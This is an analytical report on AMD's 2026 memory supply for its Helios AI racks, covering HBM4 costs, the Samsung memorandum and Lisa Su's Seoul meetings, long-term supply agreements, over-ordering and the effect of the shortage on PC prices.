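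AMD therefore started on schedule. In July, OpenAI had expected to begin in the fourth quarter, and it had its first racks running by early November. However, Meta was still testing early systems, according to a Reuters report cited by 박 (2026) in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*.

AMD didn't say how many racks it has shipped, and the start date gives little indication, but its revenue forecast allows a rough estimate. AMD expects revenue to rise from $13.4 billion in the third quarter to about $17 billion in the fourth. If the whole $3.6 billion increase came from Helios racks at $3 million each, AMD would ship 1,200 more racks than in the third quarter, or 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. The true number is probably lower, because AMD's sales of server processors are growing too. So most of the HBM4 for OpenAI's first gigawatt and for Anthropic's order will go into racks that AMD ships in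 2027 or later. AMD expects OpenAI's deployments to speed up throughout 2027.

Su said in November that Helios deployments would rise substantially in the fourth quarter as HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others began shipping systems. The shortage she described in October came as AMD was moving from its first deliveries to large ones.

### What the HBM4 costs

AMD does not disclose what it pays for HBM4, so outsiders can only estimate a range for the memory's share of an accelerator's cost. Each accelerator uses 12 stacks and each rack uses 864, so a $100 increase in the price of a stack adds $1,200 to the cost of an accelerator and $86,400 to the cost of a rack.

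At $500 per stack, the memory would cost $6,000 per accelerator and $432,000 per rack, or 14% of a $3 million rack. At $1,000 per stack, it would cost $12,000 per accelerator and $864,000 per rack, or 29%. Both stack prices are illustrative, not reported, but the effect of a higher price matters because Micron has said that HBM prices for 2027 will be much higher.

HBM4 makes up a larger share of AMD's cost than of the rack's price, because the price includes AMD's profit. AMD expects a company-wide gross margin of about 55% in the fourth quarter. At that margin, a $3 million Helios rack would cost $1.35 million to make, and HBM4 at $500 a stack would account for almost a third of that. Margins on Helios may well be lower, which would raise the estimated cost and reduce the memory's share.

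### Why one missing part can stop a rack

AMD needs all the parts of a rack in fixed proportions, so the scarcest part limits how many racks it can complete. If it has enough HBM4 for 900 racks and enough of everything else for 1,000, it can finish only 900. The processor dies for the other 7,200 accelerators would sit unused until more memory arrived, along with the server processors and switches for 100 racks. The missing 86,400 stacks would cost $43 million at $500 each, but not having them would delay $300 million of sales. This gives AMD a strong reason to pay more for memory when supplies are short.

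An HBM shortage is particularly hard to work around. The stacks sit inside the same package as the processor, so AMD can't ship an accelerator with eleven stacks and add the twelfth later. It can't substitute spare HBM3E either, because those stacks have half as many data connections.

AMD and its customers can work around a shortage of DDR5 more easily than a shortage of HBM4 because DDR5 plugs into sockets. A customer short of 64-gigabyte modules could start with smaller ones and replace them when supply improves. But each tray's server processor needs some DDR5 to run, so a DDR5 shortage can also leave four expensive accelerators idle.

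AMD designed the Helios rack so that a technician can remove one tray while the other 23 keep working. A customer in a hurry might therefore accept a rack with 17 of its 18 compute trays and add the last one later. Until then, the rack would have one-eighteenth less computing power and HBM4. This would help if a few accelerators were late, but it would do little about a shortage across hundreds of racks, because AMD would be spreading the same number of finished accelerators over more racks.

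More HBM4 alone would not guarantee more racks, because a shortage of another part could then limit production. When an analyst asked in November whether AMD could sell more if it had more components, Su said the company was working with suppliers on wafers, substrates and advanced packaging as well as memory. Customers also need buildings and electricity ready when the racks arrive.

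## AMD's deals and talks with Samsung and SK hynix

AMD needs 864 stacks of HBM4 for every Helios rack it sells. Its main public supply arrangement is a memorandum of understanding signed with Samsung in March 2026, which states intent but sets no volumes or prices. On 7 October, the day after her remarks in Taipei, Su went to Seoul and met the heads of SK hynix and of Samsung's chip business. Several Korean newspapers expected new memory orders to follow. AMD's accounts show that its commitments to suppliers had already more than tripled in the year to June.

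### The March memorandum with Samsung

Su and Jun Young-hyun, the vice chairman who runs Samsung's chip business, signed the memorandum on 18 March at Samsung's factory complex in Pyeongtaek. Samsung (2026) and AMD (2026) published almost the same text. AMD's version adds the legal caution that American companies attach to forecasts, which lists AMD's reliance on other companies for memory among the risks.

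AMD and Samsung used their strongest wording for HBM4, where they "will align on primary HBM4 supply" for the MI455X. They will also work together on fast DDR5 memory suited to AMD's Venice server processors and the Helios rack. That sounds more like joint engineering than a purchase, and server makers usually buy their own DDR5. They agreed only to discuss whether Samsung might make future AMD products as a contract chipmaker (foundry).

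Neither company defined "primary", but it most naturally means that Samsung will supply more of the MI455X's HBM4 than anyone else. SK hynix and Micron could still supply the rest. The published text doesn't promise that Samsung will serve AMD ahead of other customers, though 헤럴드경제 미주판's *AMD 리사 수, 삼성·SK 반도체 수장 연쇄 회동…HBM 동맹 강화* (2026) uses a Korean term that translates as "priority supplier", which could suggest such a promise in English.

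The three gigawatts of AMD deployments that an analyst mentioned for 2027 would need 8 to 11 million memory stacks. Even if "primary" means only a little over half, Samsung would supply at least 4 to 5.5 million of them, and its rivals could compete for almost as many.

Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Samsung ink memory supply memorandum for EPYC and Instinct products* describes the aim as ensuring that AMD has enough memory for its next processors and accelerators throughout their life. AMD probably wants this, but a memorandum without volumes cannot guarantee it. The published terms would not oblige Samsung to deliver a particular number of stacks to AMD if Samsung's output fell short or another customer offered more. AMD must place firm orders to receive any memory, and those orders are confidential.

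Samsung was already the main supplier of HBM3E for AMD's MI350X and MI355X accelerators before the memorandum. But the MI455X doesn't need the fastest HBM4, so a rival with slower stacks could also meet AMD's needs.

### SK hynix and the first HBM

AMD and SK hynix jointly developed the first HBM built with through-silicon vias and completed the first product in 2014, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판. That memory reached the market in 2015 in AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, a gaming graphics card (권 and 황, 2026, *AMD 리사 수, 삼성서 3시간16분…전영현과 'AI 동맹' 확대 논의*).

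Since then, Nvidia has become a much more important HBM customer for SK hynix, and AMD has come to rely mainly on Samsung. Their early work together may help AMD and SK hynix engineers cooperate, but it doesn't entitle AMD to any of SK hynix's current output. Su did not meet SK hynix's management when she visited South Korea in March.

### 7 October in Seoul

Su had planned to spend two days in South Korea but cut the trip to one because of urgent business in Washington. She first met a vice minister of science and a group of Korean AI companies, then Kwak Noh-jung, SK hynix's chief executive. After that she attended an AMD event for gamers. She arrived at Samsung's offices in the Seocho district at 4:44 p.m. and stayed for 3 hours and 16 minutes, including dinner.

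The meeting with Kwak was private. In *AMD 리사 수, 삼성전자-SK하이닉스 반도체 수장 만나..AI 협력 행보 강화*, 윤 and 임 (2026) report hearing that it took place somewhere in Seoul, but cite no confirmation from either company. They and 헤럴드경제 미주판 call it the pair's first meeting in South Korea, which doesn't rule out earlier meetings elsewhere. Neither account gives the meeting's length or topics.

Reporters saw more of the Samsung visit. Kim Jae-june, who handles Samsung's strategy for HBM and server memory customers, and Cho Sang-yeon, who heads its American chip business, met Su in the lobby. Su brought Jack Huynh, who runs AMD's computing and graphics group. Huynh's presence might point to talks about memory or chipmaking for PCs, but he was in Seoul for the gamer event anyway.

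Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, and the head of its foundry business, Han Jin-man, reportedly missed the dinner. Su had met both in March. Han's absence is weak evidence against a foundry agreement that evening, since Samsung would normally want him there to conclude one.

Su told reporters on arrival that she would discuss a broader partnership with Samsung, and on leaving she called it a great partner. When they asked about progress on foundry work, she gave no details of a contract. Her most definite announcement that day, unrelated to memory, was that AMD planned to open an AI research centre in South Korea by the end of the year.

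Su spent longer with Samsung than with SK hynix, which 권 and 황 find notable, but the time at Samsung included a meal, and the two companies had more than memory to discuss. AMD had recently agreed to buy World Labs, a startup whose AI models represent three-dimensional space, for about $8.2 billion. Reporters therefore also asked Su about working with Samsung on AI for robots and other machines.

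### What each company wants

AMD needs a second large supplier of HBM4 partly in case Samsung's newer manufacturing process produces too many faulty dies. A second supplier would also help AMD negotiate lower prices. SK hynix, the largest HBM maker, is the obvious candidate.

SK hynix has less to gain. It can already sell everything it makes, so it has little need for another customer in the short run, and extra stacks for AMD might have to come out of Nvidia's allocation. But a bigger AMD business would make SK hynix less dependent on Nvidia and could help it recover some of the market share it lost over the past year. AMD's best offer is probably a commitment lasting several years, which would protect SK hynix if demand weakened.

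Samsung wants to sell HBM to several large customers, including AMD, and to win more orders for its most advanced foundry processes. Its foundry business already makes the base dies for Samsung's HBM4 stacks on a 4-nanometre process, but orders for AMD's processors would bring in far more revenue.

### The possible chipmaking deal

The most specific forecast of a foundry deal comes from Eugene Investment & Securities, a South Korean broker. Its analyst Son In-jun told a seminar in Seoul on 6 October that TSMC was struggling to meet all the demand for advanced chips. 권 and 황 describe a roadmap from Eugene in which AMD's gaming GPUs and its notebook and server CPUs are added to Samsung's 2-nanometre process in the first half of 2028. They add that AMD has not confirmed any of this.

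A 2028 date is plausible because AMD would have to adapt its designs to Samsung's process and test the results. A deal on that schedule would not help AMD meet its pledge to increase supply substantially in 2027. The roadmap does not include Instinct accelerators, so the deal would help them only indirectly. If Samsung made some of AMD's CPUs, AMD could use more of its TSMC wafers for accelerators, and it would then need even more HBM.

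The published terms do not make Samsung's memory supply conditional on foundry orders, but the prospect of those orders gives Samsung a reason to favour AMD when memory is short. Tom's Hardware similarly presents memory as AMD's gain from the memorandum and a chance at foundry work as Samsung's. Su kept the possibility of foundry work open at the gamer event in October, where she named wafers and packaging as well as memory among the areas where AMD could work with South Korean companies.

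### Who expected new memory purchases

Talk of new deals began before Su's trip to South Korea. On 30 September, SamMobile, a website that follows Samsung, published *Samsung may clinch new deals as AMD's Lisa Su heads to South Korea* (Farooqui, 2026). *AMD CEO to visit S. Korea this week for partnerships* (2026), a Yonhap news agency report in The Korea Herald, was more cautious and said Su would meet chip executives and government officials.

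Much of the Korean coverage on 7 October came out before the Samsung meeting ended, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears. *리사 수, 전영현·곽노정 연쇄 회동…HBM·파운드리 협력 주목* (조 and 심, 2026), published at 3:29 p.m., named HBM and foundry work as the subjects to watch. The summary of *AMD 리사 수 방한, 삼성·SK 반도체 수장 만난다* (고, 2026), published at 3:43 p.m., puts HBM4 on the agenda with SK hynix. It also describes talks with Samsung about HBM3E and HBM4 in the past tense, an hour before Su arrived there.

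고 made the clearest prediction of a large purchase in *리사 수, 전영현과 전격 회동···HBM·파운드리 협력 넓히나* (2026), published at 5:36 p.m. while Su was still inside. 고 wrote that Samsung might supply more HBM4 and sign a long-term contract. 윤 and 임 likewise suggested that AMD and SK hynix might widen their cooperation on HBM4 and other fast memory. 권 and 황 published at 10:32 p.m., after Su had left, and reported no new memory contract.

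These reports relied on the March memorandum, AMD's need for more accelerators, and the jobs of the people who met Su. For example, *AMD 리사 수, 전영현과 재회…삼성전자와 AI 반도체 협력 논의* (황, 2026) inferred from the presence of Kim and Cho that cooperation on chips was likely to be a main subject. That is a sensible inference about the agenda, but it is not evidence that AMD placed an order, and none of the reports cited a document or a named official saying that it had.

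Most of the predictions concerned HBM4, the memory in AMD's current accelerator. DDR5 appeared mainly because the memorandum covers it. 권 and 황 expected competition over the next generation of HBM to intensify, but they didn't connect this to a particular AMD purchase. A multi-year contract would probably have to cover later generations, since AMD plans new accelerators in 2027 and 2028.

### What AMD had already committed to buy

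AMD's third quarter ended on 26 September, eleven days before the Seoul meetings. Its results therefore cannot include orders from those meetings, but they do show how much AMD was buying beforehand.

AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing with the American securities regulator, reports $30.3 billion of unconditional commitments on 27 June. These are orders and contracts that AMD cannot cancel without significant penalties. The total was $9.4 billion in June 2025, $12.1 billion that September and $25.7 billion in March 2026, according to OpenCapital's *Advanced Micro Devices Balance Sheet Statement*, which compiles figures from company filings. The commitments more than tripled in the year to June 2026, while quarterly revenue rose by 50%.

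Most of the increase in unconditional commitments came between September 2025 and March 2026. AMD's agreements with its own customers are a more likely cause than the Samsung memorandum, which was signed ten days before the end of that period and, as a statement of intent, does not count as an unconditional commitment. AMD signed agreements for up to six gigawatts each with OpenAI in October 2025 and Meta in February 2026. To prepare for them, it had to order wafers and other parts as well as memory.

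AMD does not disclose how much of the total is for memory. The total also includes wafers, substrates, other components, cloud computing capacity, software and technology licences. Memory prices were rising too, so an increase in dollars may overstate the increase in gigabytes.

AMD was probably buying parts in 2026 for products it would sell in 2027. It had commitments of $17.4 billion due in the second half of 2026, while its cost of sales for those six months should be about $13.5 billion, based on the revenue and adjusted gross margins it reported for the third quarter and forecast for the fourth. Cloud computing and software account for some of the difference. Commitments due in 2027 rose from $2.7 billion in March to $5.5 billion in June.

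That was still a small part of what AMD would need. On its November results call, AMD forecast revenue growth of more than 80% in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). AMD's results and forecast imply revenue of about $52 billion in 2026, so 80% growth would take it to about $94 billion. At a gross margin of 55%, the products would cost AMD about $42 billion. The commitments due in 2027 came to 13% of that. Even allowing for parts bought early, AMD still had most of its 2027 purchases left to make in June.

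The newspapers were almost certainly right to expect AMD to buy more memory, regardless of the Seoul meetings, because AMD could not approach its 2027 forecast without buying much more HBM4. They had much less basis for predicting which company would sell it, or that AMD would sign a long-term contract.

### What the third-quarter accounts add

AMD's revenue rose 45% from a year earlier to $13.4 billion in the third quarter, and its data centre revenue rose 97% to $8.5 billion. AMD attributed the data centre growth to demand for its server processors and the launch of the MI450 series, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). Su expected growth to speed up in the fourth quarter as output of Helios and Venice increased. AMD probably already had much of the HBM4 for that quarter's Helios racks, because the stacks have to reach a packaging plant well before the finished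 racks ship.

The balance sheet is consistent with that. The figures below come from OpenCapital's *Advanced Micro Devices AMD Balance Sheet Statement*. Inventories include parts, unfinished chips and finished products. Accounts payable are bills AMD has received but not yet paid.

| End of quarter | Inventories | Accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $7.3 billion | $3.5 billion |
| December 2025 | $7.9 billion | $2.9 billion |
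| March 2026 | $8.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| June 2026 | $8.5 billion | $5.4 billion |
| September 2026 | $11.5 billion | $7.8 billion |

AMD's inventories rose by $3 billion in the third quarter, more than twice as much as in the previous three quarters combined. Growing sales, rather than stockpiling, explain most of the increase. In June, inventories were 1.44 times the cost of sales in the following quarter. In September, they were about 1.5 times the cost of sales implied by AMD's fourth-quarter forecast. If the ratio had stayed at 1.44, inventories would still have reached about $11 billion, so sales growth accounts for all but around $0.5 billion of the increase.

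HBM4 probably made up less than half of the new inventory. Even if Helios accounted for all the revenue growth AMD expected in the fourth quarter, the roughly 1,200 extra racks would contain about a million HBM4 stacks. At an illustrative price of $500 to $1,000 each, those stacks would cost $0.5 billion to $1 billion, or roughly a sixth to a third of the increase in inventories. The rest would be processors, other parts and finished products.

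AMD's accounts payable rose by $2.4 billion in the same quarter, so it had probably received much of the new inventory without yet paying for it, although accounts payable also include bills for equipment and services. Many of Micron's customers, by contrast, have paid deposits to reserve future supply.

AMD had probably not paid a memory maker a deposit of several billion dollars by June. It would record such a deposit under prepaid expenses and other assets, a category on which it spent a net $991 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $377 million a year earlier. The $991 million covers every supplier and includes some items unrelated to supply.

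A deposit in the third quarter is harder to rule out. OpenCapital's figures imply that AMD's prepaid expenses and other current assets rose by only about $0.4 billion, but long-term assets other than property, goodwill and acquired intangibles rose by about $2.4 billion. That increase could include a deposit for several years of memory, but it could also include leases, tax assets or stakes in other companies.

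AMD could certainly afford a deposit. It had $15.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and in May it had replaced a $3 billion bank credit line with a $5 billion one. Any deposit or firm order that followed the Seoul meetings would first affect the accounts for the quarter ending on 26 December.

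## How AMD plans memory with suppliers and customers

Su gave her fullest account of AMD's response to the shortage to Korean reporters in Seoul on 7 October, between meetings with SK hynix and Samsung. She called memory supply "very tight", according to 권 of ZDNet Korea. She said AMD had asked memory makers to expand capacity as fast as possible and was working with major customers to optimise their memory use. She also said she had returned to South Korea after seven months not just to secure memory, but because building a supply chain requires planning three to five years ahead.

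Helping customers use less memory works much faster than asking suppliers for more. A memory maker needs years to expand, but a customer can specify less memory in its next server order.

### Why three to five years

Korean reports differ on what Su meant by three to five years. 권 of iNews24 quotes her as saying that AMD and its partners should plan that far ahead together, while 헤럴드경제 미주판 reports that she wanted the partnerships themselves to last that long. The second version sounds closer to a long contract, but neither is evidence that AMD has signed a five-year agreement, since a company can discuss its needs for 2030 with a supplier without either side promising anything.

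The horizon fits the time it takes to add supply. Dan Kim, TechInsights' strategy chief, puts that at more than three years (박, 2026, *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다*). Samsung said in October that extra investment in 2027 would add little to its output even in 2028 (The Korea Daily, 2026, *memory semiconductor LTA*). If memory makers act on Su's request, most of the new supply will probably arrive in 2029 or later. To keep its promise for 2027, AMD has to win a larger share of what existing and nearly finished factories can make.

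AMD cannot know exactly which memory it will need in 2030 because its later accelerators may use different stacks. A plan that far ahead can cover rough totals, such as gigabytes of HBM per year, and leave the details for later.

A request to expand doesn't commit AMD to buying anything, so a memory maker has reason to discount it. A signed order is much better evidence of demand, and Samsung plans to build cleanroom space first and install the machines as demand requires.

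### From forecast to wafer

AMD has not published its purchasing procedure, but chip companies that buy HBM generally start with a forecast based on when customers expect their data centres to be ready, then work backwards from those dates.

Suppose customers want 1,000 Helios racks in December 2027, which would need 864,000 HBM stacks. If assembling and shipping the racks takes two months, and packaging the accelerators takes another two, the stacks must reach the packaging plant by the start of August. If stacking takes a month and processing the wafers takes three, the memory maker has to start in April. All of these durations except the three months for wafers are assumptions, but on any realistic schedule AMD would order memory long before it knows whether the customers' buildings will be finished on time.

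Buyers usually update such forecasts every month or quarter. The nearest months are firm orders, and later ones can still change.

### Qualifying a supplier's HBM

AMD can rely only on memory that it has qualified, meaning tested and approved for a particular accelerator. The memory maker sends samples. The accelerator company checks that they run at the required speed, mounts them beside the processor, and tests the whole package under heat and heavy use for weeks or months. The memory maker must also show that it can produce the same quality in volume.

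HBM4 is an industry standard, but each maker's stacks need their own approval because the makers use different base dies, DRAM processes and ways of joining the layers. Micron reported in June 2026 that it was shipping HBM4 in high volume for its lead customer and had sent samples to several others for qualification. It did not name them.

In Seoul, Su said both Samsung and SK hynix had given AMD a great deal of support in developing and shipping its MI450 and Helios systems. Her comment is the best public sign that AMD has qualified SK hynix's HBM4 as well as Samsung's, though she did not say so directly.

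A supplier's late approval can disrupt AMD's plan for the whole year. Three gigawatts of Helios would need 8 to 11 million stacks in 2027. If AMD expected a second supplier to provide 30% of them and that supplier's approval came one quarter late, AMD would lose 0.6 to 0.8 million stacks, enough for about 700 to 950 racks. AMD could avoid some of the loss if its main supplier had stacks to spare, but that is unlikely in a shortage.

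### What long-term agreements fix

A long-term supply agreement sets how much memory the maker will supply and the customer will buy, how the price is determined, and often a deposit. Memory makers signed many such agreements in 2026. Chen (2026), in *Samsung*, reported in July that Samsung was moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements. The Korea Daily describes this range as a goal for 2030 that Samsung had nearly reached by October. Samsung extends its agreements through annual negotiations. Its customers now include phone, car and network equipment companies as well as AI companies.

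SK hynix's agreements typically last five years, and the price follows the market within an agreed range. They cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). The Korea Daily reports that SK hynix has practically sold out of DRAM and HBM through 2029, counting deals still under negotiation.

Supply-chain sources gave somewhat different figures to Han (2026), in *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity*.

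| Maker | Agreements signed | Coverage, according to the company | Capacity tied up, according to Han's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 10, with 10 more in negotiation | Close to its goal of 60–70% of capacity | About 70% |
| SK hynix | 14 | More than half of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | About 70% |
| Micron | 26 | More than 75% of 2027 output | About 60% |

The last two columns measure different things. A maker can reserve capacity for agreements it is still negotiating, and Micron's 75% may include orders outside its five-year agreements. But from all the figures, a buyer without an agreement appears to be competing for less than half of the industry's output.

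Neither Samsung nor SK hynix named the customers in these accounts, so AMD may or may not be among them.

### Deposits and who they protect

Micron has disclosed the most about deposits. By June 2026, it had signed agreements with customers including four of the largest cloud companies and nine smaller automotive suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). Customers had put up $18 billion in cash and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay, and they lose that money if they back out. The agreements covered about 20% of Micron's DRAM volume, according to *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, Platform Aeronaut's transcript of the company's June call.

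At the time, the minimum revenue Micron could enforce under the agreements was $100 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Customers had pledged 22% of that minimum. The share was 21% at the end of September.

The deposits protect Micron if demand falls, and it can spend the cash on new factories in the meantime. The customer gets a more secure supply but takes on some of the risk the memory maker normally bears. It also can't use the money for anything else, which at an interest rate of 5% costs $50 million a year on a $1 billion deposit.

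If AMD signed on similar terms, the sums would be large but affordable. The 8 to 11 million stacks for three gigawatts would cost $4 billion to $5.5 billion at an illustrative $500 each. AMD would pledge one-fifth of that, or $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, for one year's supply, and $4 billion to $5.5 billion for five years at the same volume.

### Matching memory to everything else

Su called the chip industry a team sport. Kwon of iNews24 takes her to mean that companies making memory, processors and packaging have to match their technology and delivery schedules. Late HBM4 deliveries delay accelerators, while early ones leave AMD paying for memory it can't use until the processors arrive.

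A company can keep production going through a short delay by holding a reserve of memory, but the reserve could not make up for a supplier that delivered too little all year. If AMD shipped 10,000 racks a year, a four-week reserve of HBM4 would be about 665,000 stacks, worth $332 million at $500 each.

Buyers can also protect themselves by buying the same part from two suppliers, or by designing products that depend less on scarce memory. IDC reports that companies across the industry are reconsidering both.

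### What customers commit and what they buy themselves

AMD's forecast starts with its customers, who tell it how many accelerators they want and when each data centre will have electricity and cooling. The forecast helps AMD decide how much memory to order. Some customers also make binding commitments, and only these give AMD a claim on the customer if it orders too much.

Customers can buy some of the memory directly. The cloud companies in Micron's agreements can secure DDR5 for their own servers, whichever company makes the processors. For a Helios rack, this could mean that AMD or the rack's manufacturer has to obtain 18 terabytes less memory. Customers can't supply HBM4 separately because it has to be inside the accelerator's package before they receive it.

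### AMD's advice on server memory

Su's Korean interviewers did not report how AMD and its major customers were optimising memory use. But in July, AMD had advised ordinary server buyers to match each server's memory to its workload instead of giving every server the same amount. The table lists some of its recommendations.

| Work | Processors × cores | Memory per core | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
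| Running AI models | 2 × 96 | 12 GB | 2,304 GB |
| General virtualisation | 2 × 32 | 32 GB | 2,048 GB |
| Structured data analytics | 1 × 64 | 24 GB | 1,536 GB |
| Media streaming | 2 × 64 | 6 GB | 768 GB |
| Developing and testing applications | 2 × 64 | 4 GB | 512 GB |
| Web serving | 1 × 32 | 12 GB | 384 GB |
| File and print services | 1 × 16 | 8 GB | 128 GB |

If a company allotted 16 GB to every core, a 128-core server for testing applications would have 2,048 GB, four times what AMD recommends. The extra 1,536 GB would equip 96 PCs with 16 GB each. The same rule would give a virtualisation server, which divides one machine among many users or programs, half the memory it needs. AMD describes its figures as general guidance and expects buyers to check them against their own workloads.

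AMD also argued against waiting for prices to fall. It said a server that cost about $25,000 nine months earlier might now cost $35,000 to $40,000, mostly without better performance. But it expected the constraints to last several quarters, and warned that a company that waited would lose productivity and miss the savings from replacing many old servers with fewer new ones.

The author was a marketing director for AMD's server processors, and AMD loses a processor sale whenever a customer postpones a server. Money saved on memory can also go towards more processors. The advice on sizing memory is still sound, because memory that a program never uses doesn't improve its performance. The case against waiting is weaker because AMD put no figures on the cost of delay. If the price of a server fell from $37,500 today back to $25,000 in 18 months, the server would need to earn or save a company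 about $700 a month to justify buying it now. A busy company with failing equipment could easily gain that much, but one whose old servers still work well might not.

In November, AMD unveiled a way to use AI to reduce server memory costs, according to *AMD Leverages AI to Slash Server Memory Costs* (Kwon, 2026).

### Reusing modules and storing data in fewer bits

Server owners can also move memory from retired machines into new ones, an industry practice that AMD did not recommend in its July advice. It works best between servers that take the same type of module. Older DDR4 modules do not fit DDR5 slots, but some servers can use them through a separate controller, with slower access.

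As memory gets scarcer, AI companies can use much less of it by storing a model's data in fewer bits. A model with 400 billion parameters takes 400 GB at eight bits per parameter and 200 GB at four. An MI455X has 432 GB of memory, so the eight-bit version leaves room for three conversations that need 10 GB each, and the four-bit version leaves room for 23. The operator has to check the results, because rounding the numbers can make the model less accurate.

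In a full rack, reducing the memory each conversation uses can make room for more conversations than shrinking the model does. If all 72 accelerators share one copy of this model, switching from eight-bit to four-bit parameters raises the number of conversations the rack can hold from about 3,070 to 3,090. Halving the memory per conversation instead would raise it to about 6,140. Shrinking the parameters helps more when each rack holds many copies of the model.

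None of this reduces the amount of HBM4 in each accelerator, which AMD sets when it designs the package. Customers get more work from each accelerator and could order fewer, but while demand exceeds supply, most will probably order the same number and serve more users.

AMD's Jack Huynh said in Seoul that lighter AI models can run on PCs instead of in the cloud, which improves privacy and cuts cloud costs. That could reduce some of the demand for HBM, but the PCs would need enough DDR5 to hold the models. AMD would also benefit, since it sells PC processors.

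### When the forecast is wrong

Suppose a chip company expects to sell 1,000 racks the size of Helios. It signs a take-or-pay agreement for 864,000 HBM stacks at $500 each, or $432 million in total.

If customers buy only 700 racks, the chip company has to pay $130 million for 259,200 stacks it does not need. It may be able to use them in later racks, but selling them is difficult because another accelerator company would have to qualify them first. It can ask its customers to cover the loss if they made binding commitments to buy all 1,000 racks, but it bears the loss itself if they only gave forecasts. The memory maker still gets paid unless the chip company cannot pay. In that case, an untouched deposit of one-fifth of the contract would cover about two-thirds of the missing $130 million.

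If customers want 1,300 racks, the company is short by the same 259,200 stacks, and the memory maker doesn't have to supply them. At $3 million per rack and a 55% gross margin, the company loses or postpones $900 million of sales and $495 million of gross profit. Its customers may also have empty data centres.

Even if the company forecasts volume correctly, it can still overpay if prices fall. With a price floor of $400 and a market price of $300, it would pay $86 million more than a buyer with no agreement.

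The company should commit to more memory than it expects to need, because a shortage costs much more than a surplus. Memory for one more rack costs $432,000 if the rack doesn't sell and brings in $1.65 million of gross profit if it does, so the extra memory is worth ordering if the rack has more than about a 21% chance of selling. If the company also had to commit to the processors and all the other parts, for a total of $1.35 million per rack, the chance would have to be above 45%.

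### How over-ordering exaggerates a shortage

Buyers also have a reason to over-order when they expect suppliers to ration. For example, three companies might each need 100 stacks from a maker that has 240, a true shortage of 20%. The maker fills the same percentage of every order. If all three order the 100 they need, each gets 80. If one orders 125, it gets 92 and the others get 74. The others soon learn to order 125 as well. Each then gets 80 again, but orders now total 375 and the shortage appears to be 36%.

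Buyers can also exaggerate demand by asking several makers for the same memory. SK hynix, which makes about half of the world's HBM by revenue, said in October that customers had requested more than twice as much as it could supply. If every buyer asked SK hynix for all the HBM it needed, requests would be about twice the company's capacity even if the industry as a whole had no shortage. That is an extreme case, and other evidence, such as the steep rise in prices, makes it clear that the shortage is real, but the volume of requests is a poor measure of its size.

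The same problem affects a remark by an unnamed professor of semiconductor engineering in *AI 메모리 수요 폭증…삼성·SK·마이크론·CXMT '속도전'* (권, 2026). The professor said that orders exceeded production capacity "one or two times" over, whereas a 1% shortage used to be enough to move prices sharply. The professor did not claim that buyers were inflating their orders, but gave no estimate of how much they would actually use. *Továbbra sem látszik a memóriaválság vége* (Asztalos, 2026) relays a Korean report that some Samsung customers want more than their existing allocations, with agreements that could run until 2031. Those requests may reflect real growth, fear of rationing or both.

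Larger reserves add to orders too. A company that raises its stock of memory from four weeks' supply to eight has to order about 8% more that year, even if it builds no more accelerators. When it decides it no longer needs the extra reserve, its orders fall by the same amount.

Binding agreements discourage over-ordering because the buyer has to pay for what it orders. The $32 billion that Micron's customers have pledged is much better evidence of demand than non-binding requests. Those customers can still misjudge how many data centres they will fill, and they too have good reason to order more than they expect to need.

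## What the shortage has done to PCs and AMD's PC business

The shortage has mainly raised prices for PC buyers, and sometimes the model they want is unavailable. It also affects AMD, which sells PC processors but not PC memory, because buyers who can't afford the memory don't buy the processor either. AMD's PC revenue still grew in the third quarter of 2026. But the company expects PC sales to fall by at least 10% in 2027, and its technology chief, Mark Papermaster, told investors that this would free memory for servers.

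### From a contract price to a shop price

Large PC makers buy memory at contract prices, weeks or months before they sell the finished machines. By early November 2026, bulk prices for DDR5 had risen for nine months in a row and doubled since the end of 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *DDR5價格連9月漲、較2025年底已翻倍 PC供應鏈卡在HBM排擠效應* (2026). If the whole increase came in those nine months, prices rose an average of 8% a month.

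The doubling understates the full increase because PC makers were already paying more by the end of 2025. If DDR5 contract prices rose by about 40% in the last quarter of 2025, as Samsung's average DRAM price did, they were about 2.8 times their September 2025 level by November 2026.

TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports that average DRAM prices rose 47% in the second quarter of 2026. That average includes server memory, so it doesn't show what PC makers paid. The price of flash memory, which PCs use for storage, rose 63% in the same quarter.

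None of these are retail prices. A shop may keep its old price while it sells stock it bought earlier, or raise the price at once because new stock will cost more. If the contract price of memory doubles, the price of a PC does not double, since memory is only one of its parts.

### What a doubling adds to a laptop

Suppose a laptop maker paid $60 for 16 GB of DDR5 at the end of 2025 and $120 in November 2026. The doubling comes from DIGITIMES, but the dollar amounts and the laptop prices in the table are illustrative. Parts account for 62.5% of each laptop's original price.

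| | Cheap laptop | Mid-range laptop | Expensive laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original shop price | $400 | $800 | $1,600 |
| Memory | 16 GB | 16 GB | 32 GB |
| Rise in memory cost | $60 | $60 | $120 |
| New price if the buyer pays only the extra cost | $460 | $860 | $1,720 |
| New price if maker and shop keep their percentage margins | $496 | $896 | $1,792 |

The price of the cheap laptop rises by 15% to 24%, and the prices of the other two rise by 7.5% to 12%. People who buy cheap laptops are also the least able to pay more.

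The maker could keep the cheap laptop at $400 by fitting 8 GB of memory instead of 16 GB. The buyer would then pay the old price for half the memory, and many thin laptops have soldered memory that the owner can't upgrade. If contract prices doubled again, even the 8 GB would cost $120, and the maker would have to raise the price or stop selling the model.

### Cheap models and missing ones

The market research firm IDC expects PC makers to keep passing their costs on to customers and to focus on expensive machines. It describes this as "decapitating" the low end of the market. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) calls the cheap PC an endangered species.

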